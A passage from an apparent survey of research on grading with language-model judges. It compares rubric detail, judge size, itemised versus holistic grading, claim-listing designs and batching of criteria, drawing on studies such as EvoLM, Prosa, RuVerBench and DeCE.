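This explanation fits the results, but no one has tested it properly. A proper test would need at least three judges of clearly different capability grading the same task with the same criteria, and a separate measure of how well each judge answers the small questions.

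### Rubrics written for a small judge

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* claims that larger judges tolerate vaguer rubrics, based on a training experiment in *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues trained one model both to answer questions and to write rubrics for grading its answers. The judge was a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters, which they did not train. To improve the rubrics, they gave the judge a recent answer and an answer from earlier in training, and assumed that the recent one was better. The rubric then earned a reward:

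reward = 0.7 × (score of the recent answer − score of the earlier answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric's format is valid, otherwise 0)

Any criterion that helped the judge tell the two answers apart therefore earned more, whether or not a person would have thought it important.

The criteria became much more precise after training. For a question about the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model wrote five criteria of equal weight, including one that required the answer to calculate the maximum area correctly. After training, it put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144, so the judge only had to look for that number instead of solving the problem or following a proof.

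Across 100 questions, the share of criteria that were just short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 21.9% to 0.3%. The share that contained a specific number, formula or phrase rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The average number of criteria fell from 5.0 to 3.0, while their length almost doubled. So the rubrics were more detailed but required fewer separate decisions. With a different prompt, the model learned to write more criteria, about eleven per question.

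These figures show that training with a small judge made the model's rubrics more precise. They do not show that a larger judge would have led to vaguer rubrics, because they compare the model before and after training, not different judges.

In another experiment, closer to the question here, Li and colleagues gave four judges the trained and untrained rubrics and measured how often each judge chose the better answer on two standard tests, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. The table shows accuracy with the untrained rubrics, then with the trained ones.

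| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Gain | JudgeBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2% → 46.0% | 19.8 | 36.0% → 43.4% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% → 62.4% | 22.7 | 46.6% → 62.3% | 15.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5% → 43.9% | 3.4 | 38.0% → 39.1% | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% → 28.7% | −1.4 | 24.6% → 35.7% | 11.1 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger judge gained more on both tests (interactions of −2.9 and −8.3 points), even though the smaller one was the judge used in training. The larger judge could use a more precise rubric at least as well, so the rubric did more than make up for a small judge's weakness. But both Qwen models are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the strongest judges.

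Rubrics can also suit some judges better than others for reasons unrelated to size. OLMo-3-7B gained very little. When Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer with five small judges together, one version raised OLMo-3-7B's overall JudgeBench accuracy to 47.4%.

They also repeated the whole training process with judges of different sizes. On RewardBench 2, accuracy was 22.1% with a judge of 0.6 billion parameters, 46.0% with 1.7 billion and 67.6% with 14 billion. The smallest judge did worse with rubrics trained for it than the 1.7-billion-parameter judge did with untrained ones, as we would expect if the smallest judge was too weak to benefit.

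However, a less accurate judge did not necessarily produce a worse model. The model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.3% on twelve tests of general ability, compared with 69.0% for the one trained with the 14-billion judge and 66.5% for one trained with a 4-billion judge. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubric matters more than the capability of the judge. That may be true for training, where scores only have to move the model in a useful direction on average, but the gap between 46.0% and 67.6% is large enough to matter for grading.

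Even with precise rubrics, the small judge's rankings often differed from those based on expert criteria. Li and colleagues compared how it ordered pairs of health answers with how GPT-4.1 ordered them using physicians' HealthBench criteria. The two judges agreed on 58.4% of pairs when the small judge used the trained rubrics and 53.0% when it used the untrained ones, while guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues also point out that a fixed judge limits how complex the learned criteria can be, since the rubric writer gets no reward for a criterion the judge can't apply.

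### Can itemised grading make judges interchangeable?

An evaluator may care more about whether a cheap judge can replace an expensive one than about which judge gains more. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4, graded 16 models' responses to each conversation.

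In the holistic condition, a judge read a checklist for guidance but gave one score from 1 to 10. In the itemised condition, it gave yes-or-no verdicts on about 13 criteria per conversation, all in a single call. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then ranked the models and counted how many had the same rank under the two judges that disagreed most.

| Method | Models with the same rank | Average rank correlation |
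|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 7 of 16 | 0.986 |
| Itemised | 14 of 16 | 0.998 |
| Itemised, after removing some criteria | 16 of 16 | 1.000 |

The increase from 7 to 14 is the most useful result. With holistic grading, Gemini 3 Flash ranked another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, first, while the other two judges chose GPT-5.2. With itemised grading and some criteria removed, all three chose GPT-5.2.

The perfect agreement in the last row is less impressive. To get it, Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed about a third of the criteria, including any that all 16 models passed, that all 16 failed, or that the two best models failed but the worst one passed. They chose most of the criteria to remove using the same three judges and 16 models on which they then measured agreement. Agreement might be lower with a new judge or a new set of models.

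They conclude that dividing the judgement matters more than the choice of judge, so an evaluator can use the cheapest one. Grading a new model with Gemini 3 Flash costs about $2.10. But all three judges were fairly capable. They were also among the 16 models being ranked, and came fifth, seventh and ninth, with scores between 70 and 79 out of 100. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 43 and wasn't used as a judge. The experiment therefore shows that itemised grading can make judges of similar ability interchangeable, but not whether it can do the same for a much weaker judge.

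The rankings also hide many disagreements between judges, since each model's score averages almost 13,000 verdicts. Before any criteria were removed, all three judges gave the same verdict 87.6% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, the judges would agree on all 13 criteria for only about 18% of responses. Disagreements probably cluster in difficult responses, which would make the actual figure higher. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough to rank models on a large benchmark but not to decide whether a particular response is acceptable.

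Finally, Malaquias Junior and colleagues did not compare any of these grades with human ones, so the three judges may agree on the wrong ranking. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after seeing three example responses, including one of its own, and then came first. It may deserve first place, but all three judges would also rank it first if the criteria just described how it answers.

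## Which parts of a rubric do the work?

The official answer often helps a judge grade reliably more than the criteria do, at least on exam questions that have one. On one set of exam questions, judges graded about as reliably without the criteria as with them, but much less reliably without both the criteria and the official answer. Essays seldom have an official answer, and a short rubric has worked about as well as a long one for grading them. A judge that lists the claims in a reference answer notices omissions that it misses when it lists only the claims in the answer it is grading.

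### Removing the criteria, then the answer

Lin's exam study tests Any-to-Bench, a tool that turns published exams into benchmarks. A strong model reads the exam papers once and extracts each question, its official answer and its marking criteria. Cheaper models then do all the grading. Lin tested this setup on 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from mathematics to Chinese writing.

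The six cheap judges were two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded answers that the same six configurations had written. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, partly because some questions were harder than others. Differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning improved Luna's answers by up to 0.143 of full marks, but changed the average mark a model gave as a judge by no more than 0.006.

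Lin then had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two much more expensive models, grade the same answers at the same three levels of effort. Their marks were close to those of the cheap judges. The two most expensive configurations agreed with each other slightly less than the two cheapest did (intraclass correlation of 0.813 versus 0.913).

To find out why the choice of judge mattered so little, Lin had the six cheap judges regrade the same answers to the 12 questions with the most detailed criteria, this time with less guidance. The last column below shows how far apart the judges scored different answers to the same question, relative to the gap under the full rubric. It gives the median for the five questions on which the answers clearly differed in quality.

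| What the judge had | Intraclass correlation | Rise in average score | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

Without the official answer, the judges could still solve a mathematics question and a civics question themselves, and the spread between answers on those questions stayed at 108% and 102%. The spread fell to between 30% and 36% on questions they could check only against the official answer.

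Without the official answer, Luna's marks differed from the consensus under the full rubric by 0.143 of full marks at low reasoning effort and 0.114 at high effort. More reasoning can therefore make up for some of what the rubric lacks, as the remark in *PaperBench* suggests, but here it made up for only a small part.

### Low reliability without more disagreement

The intraclass correlation can be low just because judges give nearly every answer the same mark. A simplified formula shows how much of Lin's results this explains:

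intraclass correlation = V / (V + D)

*V* is the variance from real differences between answers, and *D* is the variance from the judges. Compressed marks make *V* smaller.

On the six questions with no published criteria, the marks for different answers had a standard deviation of 0.043, so *V* was about 0.0018. For the correlation to be 0.466, *D* must have been about 0.0021. On the questions with one criterion and several levels, the standard deviation was 0.221. Putting that into the formula and leaving *D* unchanged gives a correlation of 0.96, close to the 0.953 Lin measured, so the compressed marks can explain nearly the whole gap between the two groups of questions.

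They explain less of the fall from 0.880 to 0.628. If the spread between answers had shrunk to 68% of its original size and the judges had disagreed no more, the correlation would have fallen only to about 0.77. For it to reach 0.628, *D* must also have roughly doubled. This is a rough estimate, since the 68% comes from just five questions, but it suggests that the judges both compressed their marks and disagreed more.

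The formula also suggests that the criteria may have kept the judges' scores closer together, even though the correlation doesn't show it. When Lin removed the criteria, the average gap between the highest and lowest judge grew from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks. The correlation stayed the same because the scores of different answers also moved further apart.

### Does grading really need no intelligence?

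Lin's title, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, claims more than the experiment can support. Three of the 12 questions in the ablation were writing tasks for which the examiners had published no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judge with no guidance, and removing the official answer changed nothing further. The judges also scored the six essays on any one topic within 0.04 of one another, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. The essays may have been that similar in quality, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose.

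No people graded the answers, so we can't tell which judges were more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* showed that a clearer rubric can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

The "cheap" judges were also capable models from 2026 that could probably have answered most of the questions themselves. Lin points out that the study doesn't show how weak a judge can be before the result stops holding. The weaker judges in earlier experiments, such as GPT-4o mini on *PaperBench*, graded badly even with detailed criteria.

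The study's largest gap on whether better judges need less detail is that the ablation left out the expensive models, which graded only with the full rubric. If Claude Opus 5 had stayed reliable without the official answer while Sonnet 5 did not, capability would have mattered a great deal. The study shows that extra capability adds little when the judge already has a good answer to compare with, but it doesn't show how much of that answer a stronger judge could do without.

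### When the marking scheme matters too

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, ran a similar ablation on the Thai bar exam and got a different result. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded 15 essay answers using the official marking regulation and the examiners' model answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

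Alpha was 0.77 with both documents, 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. The model answer again mattered most, but the regulation mattered too. The study used only 15 answers to three questions, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger one.

One possible reason for the difference is that the Thai regulation contains choices that nobody could work out from the model answer. For example, an essay with the right conclusion but unusable reasoning gets at most 1 mark out of 10, while one with the wrong conclusion but good reasoning gets 2 to 4. Criteria that only divide the official answer into parts, as some of Lin's probably do, add less because a capable judge can do that without them.

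Even together, the two documents didn't specify how many marks to deduct for a missing citation. One candidate reached the right conclusions about a company's contracts and discussed good faith, but did not cite the section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive. One examiner gave the answer 1 and the other two gave it 7 and 8, while the three models gave it 5.5 or 6. All six noticed the omission and disagreed only about how serious it was.

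Akarajaradwong and colleagues then tried 23 more models, from small to very large. On the three answers with this problem, 22 of the 26 models gave average marks between 5 and 8, and none consistently graded like the strict examiner. If the bar wanted the strict standard, adding a sentence about it to the regulation might have worked, but switching to a more capable judge would not have.

### Short and long rubrics for essays

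An essay question usually has no official answer, so the judge has to rely on the description of good work. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) tested how long that description needs to be. Four models graded 12,100 essays by English learners, using the exam's original 375-word rubric, a simplified 78-word version, or just an instruction to mark from 0 to 5. In the simplified version, an essay that gets 3 "covers the topic but lacks depth or clarity" and has occasional errors.

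Yoshida compared the results with expert ratings using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Judge | Short rubric compared with none | Full rubric compared with short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Better | Better, by less than 0.01 |
| Llama 3 70B | Better | Better, by less than 0.01 |
| GPT-4o mini | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Worse | Worse |

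For three of the judges, the first 78 words of the rubric improved agreement with the experts far more than the next 300 did. The full rubric made prompts about 60% longer than the short one did. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave higher marks as the rubric got longer, which moved its marks further from the experts'. Yoshida suggests that long prompts may make some models reason less well or follow instructions less closely. Even the better results had a kappa of only about 0.6, while experts typically reach 0.8 to 0.9 with one another.

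The experiment may understate the value of detail because it compared scores on only three levels. The dataset records the experts' ratings as low, medium or high, so Yoshida converted the models' marks to match. Marks of 4 and 5 both became "high", and anything below 3 became "low". If the longer rubric helped a judge tell a 4 from a 5, the comparison would not have shown it.

Example essays in a rubric can help some judges more than others. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models score school essays on traits such as ideas, organisation and word choice, with a separate call for each trait. They then added some context and three essays that human raters had already marked, one good, one average and one poor.

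On argumentative essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters on all five traits, by between 0.05 and 0.11 on Kendall's tau. Llama 3.1 70B did not improve, and its agreement fell slightly but significantly on three traits. GPT-4o started well behind Llama and ended roughly level with it. Tau depends only on the order of the essays, so the additions must have changed how GPT-4o ranked them and not just how strictly it marked. Across their experiments, Huynh and colleagues found that examples and context tended to increase agreement with people, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it.

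### Hard questions and easy ones

*Grade Like a Human* (Xie, Niu and colleagues, 2024) compared a coarse rubric, which contained only the standard answer, with a fine one that added marking criteria. With an OpenAI model as the judge, the detailed criteria helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones.

The hard questions came from a university course on operating systems. They had several parts, and some required students to run code. The finer rubric reduced the judge's average error on four of these six questions, made no difference on one and increased it on one. The largest reduction was from 6.97 marks to 4.51. The easy questions, such as what a prototype program is for, came from an older collection of short answers in computer science. The finer rubric increased the average error on five of these six questions.

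Xie and colleagues explain the difference by whether the model could answer the questions itself. It could answer the easy ones, so extra criteria only hindered it, but it needed help with the hard ones.

However, the two sets also differed in who wrote the criteria. Teaching staff wrote them for the hard questions and a language model for the easy ones. On one easy question, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks fell from 0.69 to 0.03. A drop that large looks more like the result of a bad rubric than of a model knowing the subject too well to need one. The same method of writing criteria did work on the hard questions, where the model started from the staff's criteria.

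On the hard questions, Xie and colleagues' 2024 judge still gained from criteria when it had the official answer, whereas Lin's 2026 judges gained almost nothing. We would expect this if better judges need less detail, but the two studies used different exams and measured success differently. Xie and colleagues compared the judge with people, while Lin compared judges with one another. Some of the operating-systems criteria also specify how many marks each part of the answer is worth, which even a strong judge could not work out from the answer alone.

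### One incomplete answer, graded four ways

A judge can misuse a correct reference answer. Zhang studied judges that compare the answer they are grading with a reference, then label that answer "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". A correct answer that omits part of the reference should get "partially supported".

One question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. According to the reference, construction of the bridge started on 28 July 1923, but work on the arch began on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. The four designs handle this answer as follows, with the verdicts Zhang recorded from Claude Opus 4.6 for three of them.

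| Design | What the judge lists | What it can see from the list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | Started in July 1923 | The reference supports the only claim | Supported |
| Holistic | No list of claims | – | Partially supported |
| Reference-side | Started in July 1923; arch begun in October 1928 | The answer covers one claim of two | Partially supported |
| Bidirectional | Both lists | The only claim is correct, but a date is missing | Not reported |

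The candidate-side judge has checked everything on its list and found no mistakes, but the arch isn't on the list because the candidate never mentioned it. Nothing in this method specifically directs the judge to look for omissions, however carefully it checks each claim. The reference-side list includes the arch, so the judge has to decide whether the candidate covered it.

The reference-side design has the opposite weakness. Suppose the candidate had given both dates and then added that the bridge opened in 1950, which is 18 years too late. The reference-side judge would still find both of its claims in the answer, but nothing on its list would lead it to check the extra one, which would be on the candidate-side judge's list.

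In all of these designs, the judge chooses the final label. No fixed rule requires "partially supported" when one claim is missing, so a judge can correctly list an omission and then treat it as unimportant.

### What the four designs got right

Zhang tested the designs on two answers to each of 200 questions from several datasets. For ASQA, which contains ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts, one answer was an exact copy of the reference and the other contained only the first half of the parts. For TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, one answer copied the reference and the other was wrong. The table gives each judge's accuracy as a percentage.

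| Judge | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side | Bidirectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| **TruthfulQA** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 94.5 | – | – |
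| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite did barely better on ASQA when they listed the candidate's claims than a judge that always answered "supported", which would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 46.5% with the holistic design and 87% when it listed the reference's claims.

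The holistic prompt mentioned completeness but the candidate-side prompt did not, so Zhang tested, on a sample of 50 answers, another candidate-side prompt that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic prompt. Asking the judge to consider completeness did not help when its list still covered only what the candidate had written.

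Listing both sets of claims gave worse results on ASQA than listing only the reference's, and used more text. Zhang doesn't establish why, but a long list of correct claims may make the missing ones seem less important.

Candidate-side grading is useful on TruthfulQA. One question asks which side of the road you drive on, and the reference answer is that it depends on the country. The wrong answer being graded is "on the right". When Opus 4.6 checked this claim against the reference, it correctly answered "unsupported", but with the holistic design it answered "partially supported". Candidate-side grading was more accurate than holistic grading for all four judges, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite.

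Sometimes a judge doesn't need a list. On QAMPARI, where the answers are simple lists of names, holistic judges detected almost every omission and were right more than 99% of the time. The reference-side judges did about as well but used 63% to 69% more tokens. On ASQA, they used only 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic judges.

On ASQA, choosing the right text to break into claims improved accuracy about as much as switching to a much stronger judge. Gemini Flash Lite with the reference-side design was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6 with the holistic one. Changing from holistic to reference-side grading gained 17.0 percentage points for Gemini Flash Lite and 12.5 for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had only 15 points left to gain. The change removed 83% of Opus 4.6's errors and 56% of Gemini Flash Lite's, so by that measure the stronger judge benefited more.

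### When an omission is not a mistake

Reference-side grading did so well on ASQA partly because it checks exactly what Zhang's labels are based on. The incomplete answers contain half the parts of the reference, and the judge has to find the missing half. Those answers may not always deserve a lower grade, because someone who asks when construction of a bridge started may not care about the arch.

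Zhang relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the original labels on nine, all from ASQA. For example, one question asks when the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The candidate gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but left out when Congress had passed the amendment. The original label was "partially supported", and Zhang changed it to "supported".

The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under each set of labels.

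| Judge and labels | Candidate-side | Holistic | Reference-side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, original labels | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Zhang's labels | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1, original labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, original labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The ranking of the designs reversed for every judge, although the judges' verdicts had not changed. "Supported" was now the correct verdict on the nine disputed answers, so a judge that had missed the omission got the answer right. The candidate-side and holistic designs differ by only one or two answers, and one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts, chose the labels. The sample is too small to show which design people would generally prefer, but the reversal does show that an evaluator has to decide whether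 omissions count before choosing what the judge should list.

Zhang also had Claude models write 100 new answers to ASQA questions. When the judges listed the reference's claims, they accepted only 19% to 36% of the answers as complete. Some answers probably were incomplete, so we can't tell how often the judges were wrong. But an evaluator who only wants to know whether answers are correct would reject many correct ones by grading this way.

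*Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026) offers a compromise in which a model divides the reference answer into scoring points and gives some more weight than others. If the 1923 date were worth nine points and the date of the arch one, the answer about the bridge would score 90% instead of being marked either complete or incomplete. The evaluator would still have to check that the weights were sensible.

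### Criteria from official answers in law

Reference answers in law already distinguish what an answer must contain from what would merely improve it. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, use this distinction in a method called DeCE. They had 224 questions about US law, each with an answer that legal editors had divided into "Required Information" and "Helpful Information". A language model turns the required part into criteria and checks the candidate answer against them. It also lists the candidate's own claims and checks each one against the whole official answer. This gives two scores:

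recall = required criteria met / all required criteria

precision = candidate's claims that the official answer supports / all the candidate's claims

Recall corresponds to the reference-side design and precision to the candidate-side one, but DeCE calculates each score by a fixed rule instead of letting the judge choose one label. Yu and colleagues then combine the two into a measure called F2, which gives more weight to recall:

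F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

An answer that meets every required criterion but supports only 42% of its claims would get 0.78, while one that meets 42% of the required criteria and supports all its claims would get 0.48.

Legal experts evaluated 100 answers to 20 of the questions, and Yu and colleagues compared the experts' F2 scores with those from several automated methods. All the language-model judges used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

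| Method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| One overall score from 0 to 4 | 0.35 |
| RAGChecker: claims from both answers, all equally important | 0.38 |
| G-Eval: general ratings of precision and recall | 0.42 |
| GPTScore: general ratings of precision and recall | 0.48 |
| DeCE | 0.78 |

The gap between 0.35 and 0.78 may overstate the benefit of dividing the judgement, because the comparison favours DeCE. The experts' scores were themselves calculated from recall and precision, so a judge giving one overall score had to match a formula it wasn't given. If the experts had also given one overall grade, the gap might have been much smaller. Only one expert evaluated each answer, so we also don't know how well the experts would have agreed.

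The comparison with G-Eval and GPTScore is fairer, because those methods also produced separate scores for precision and recall, with the same model and the same official answers, but had no list of specific requirements. Their lower correlations suggest that the judge needed criteria written for the particular question in addition to separate scores. RAGChecker divided both answers into claims, so its low correlation may mean that separating required information from helpful information matters too. But it differs from DeCE in other ways, and the experts measured recall as DeCE does, by checking whether an answer satisfied the criteria.

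Turning the official answers into criteria took little work, but legal editors had already written those answers and decided what was required. Experts reviewed all 979 criteria, about four per question on average, and changed 12% of them. Some were too vague. Others combined a requirement from a statute with one from a court case, or demanded a particular precedent when another would have done.

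DeCE's precision scores correlated less strongly with the experts' (0.69) than its recall scores did (0.80). A lawyer can often support the same conclusion with different cases, and no official answer lists them all. If a candidate cites a valid case that isn't in the official answer, DeCE counts the claim as unsupported. Yu and colleagues suggest having people review citations that the judge often rejects and adding the valid ones to the helpful information.

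*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes another legal method. The judge divides the candidate answer into a list of separate assertions, then adds any important information the answer left out and marks it as missing. This avoids the mistake in the bridge example if the judge notices the omission. The method can also work without an official answer, but the judge then has to work out from the legal document what the candidate should have included.

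## Should the judge decide criteria one at a time or together?

Judges are usually more accurate when they decide one criterion at a time, especially if the work is long and the evidence is scattered through it. Grading criteria in small batches lowers accuracy by only a few points on research reports, but by far more on long records of coding agents at work, even for strong judges.

### What separate calls cost

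The judge has to read the whole work again for every verdict if each criterion gets its own call, but a single call for the whole list lets it read the work once and return all the verdicts together.

input tokens = calls × (work + instructions) + total length of the criteria

Suppose a research report has 7,100 tokens, the average in a test from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). The rubric has 30 criteria of 40 tokens each, and the instructions take 400 tokens. The judge writes 60 tokens per verdict, including a short reason, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

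| Criteria per call | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 226,200 | 1,800 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 46,200 | 1,800 | 3.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 8,700 | 1,800 | 1 |

In this example, making 30 times as many calls costs about 13 times as much. If the judge wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per criterion, the ratio would fall to 3.6, because the reasoning would cost the same either way. Rao and Callison-Burch also note that separate requests increase the cost far less than the number of calls. Some providers charge less for text that repeats the start of an earlier request, so putting the work being graded before the criterion in the prompt can lower the cost.

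Separate calls are much more expensive when the work is long. The coding records in Peng and colleagues' test average 49,400 tokens, so 30 separate calls on one record would use about 1.5 million input tokens, compared with 51,000 for a single call.

### Checklists for short answers

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges can tell whether an answer follows its instructions. Each of the benchmark's 3,486 cases has one answer and one yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%.

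On a sample of these cases, they compared using a separate call for each checklist item with using one call for the whole checklist. They also had the judge either answer directly or explain its reasoning first.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, reasoning first | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
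| One criterion, reasoning first | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate calls added between 7 and 12 points, and reasoning added between 7 and 9. But the way Pan and colleagues chose the cases exaggerates the benefit of separate calls. They first had four models, including GPT-4.1, grade whole checklists, and dropped every criterion that all four agreed on. They then asked the same models about each remaining criterion separately. If the four now agreed, their verdict became the correct label, and the case went into an "easy" subset. If they still disagreed, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each gave a verdict, and the cases those two agreed on became the "hard" subset.

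The labels in the easy subset are GPT-4.1's own answers from judging each criterion alone. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% there with separate calls and 79.8% with the whole checklist. On the hard subset, where other models set the labels, separate calls improved GPT-4.1's score by only 4.2 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 5.2. Even these gains may be larger than usual, because the benchmark includes only cases on which models disagreed when given the whole checklist.

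The hard subset is also unreliable for ranking judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.0% on it, Gemini 3 Flash 79.9%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the four models whose disagreements defined the subset. In every case, at least one of the four was wrong, which lowers their scores. The top scorer, o3 at 84.8%, had helped to set the labels. All these judges date from 2025. When people checked 160 of the benchmark's labels, they agreed with 85%.

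The method also affects how much judges' scores differ. Three judges graded the same answers from a small Qwen model on another benchmark. When they graded the whole checklist at once without reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave the model 55% and GPT-4o gave it 80%. When they graded each criterion in a separate call with reasoning, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

Reasoning before the verdict may not suit every judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared different orders of verdict and explanation on medical and science questions, using Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B as judges. Putting the verdict first was the most accurate method in five of eight settings. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken explanation and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

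### Long reports and coding records

RuVerBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 1,615 criteria about research reports and 843 about the full records of coding agents, including their tool calls and failed attempts. Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

With one criterion per call, the best judges were about as accurate as the human graders. On reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7%, and the human graders averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%, and a separate group of human graders averaged 90.5% against the final labels.

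Peng and colleagues then tried larger batches with six other judges on a fifth of the benchmark. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, for three of those judges.

| Judge | Reports, 2 per call | Reports, 4 per call | Coding, 2 per call | Coding, 4 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −26.0 |
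| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −23.0 |

On reports, putting several criteria in one call made little difference, although batches of three did somewhat worse than batches of four. On coding records, all six judges lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria. Kimi K2.6 scored 84.3% on the full set of coding criteria when each had its own call, so a loss of 31 points would leave it barely better than guessing.

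A coding criterion often requires the judge to search the entire record. To check whether the agent read each file before editing it, for example, the judge has to find every edit and then look for an earlier read of that file. Four such criteria require four different searches of the same 49,000 tokens.

The exact losses are uncertain because unmet criteria carry half the weight in balanced accuracy but make up only about 17% of the coding criteria. A fifth of the benchmark would contain about 29 of them. Peng and colleagues also assign a random verdict when they cannot parse a judge's output, so badly formatted lists may cause some of the loss. Neither problem seems large enough to explain losses of more than 20 points in all three judges.

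They also tried stricter and more flexible instructions, and concluded that weaker judges are more sensitive to wording. On coding, a prompt that demanded explicit and complete evidence raised the accuracy of the two weakest judges in the test, Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5. But the strongest judge, Kimi K2.6, was also sensitive to the wording, and its accuracy fell by 9.2 points.

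Majority voting, in which the judge decides the same criterion several times and the most common verdict wins, helped a little. On coding, three votes improved accuracy by between 0.4 and 3.3 points, and more than five votes seldom added much. On reports, the gain never exceeded 1.2 points. If the judge is right with probability *p* each time and its votes are independent, the chance that three votes give the right answer is:

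p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This turns 80% accuracy into 90%, but 20% into 10%. Voting therefore makes a judge worse on criteria that it usually gets wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, these made up about a fifth of the coding criteria. Its accuracy on them fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine, and its overall score fell by 3.6 points.

### How one criterion changes the verdict on another

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls the effect of other criteria on a verdict "rubric interference". In one example, a model fills in a blank with "business ethics management" and cites no source. When Qwen3-14B judges the three criteria separately, it gives the answer 3 out of 5 for factual support because the idea is accurate but has no citation. When it judges them together, the factual support score falls to 2 and the comprehension score rises from 3 to 4.

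The researchers measured how often a judge gives a criterion the same verdict when grading it alone as when grading it in a list. The table shows this agreement before and after their proposed training method. HealthBench uses yes-or-no verdicts, and ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, uses scores from 0 to 4.

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% |
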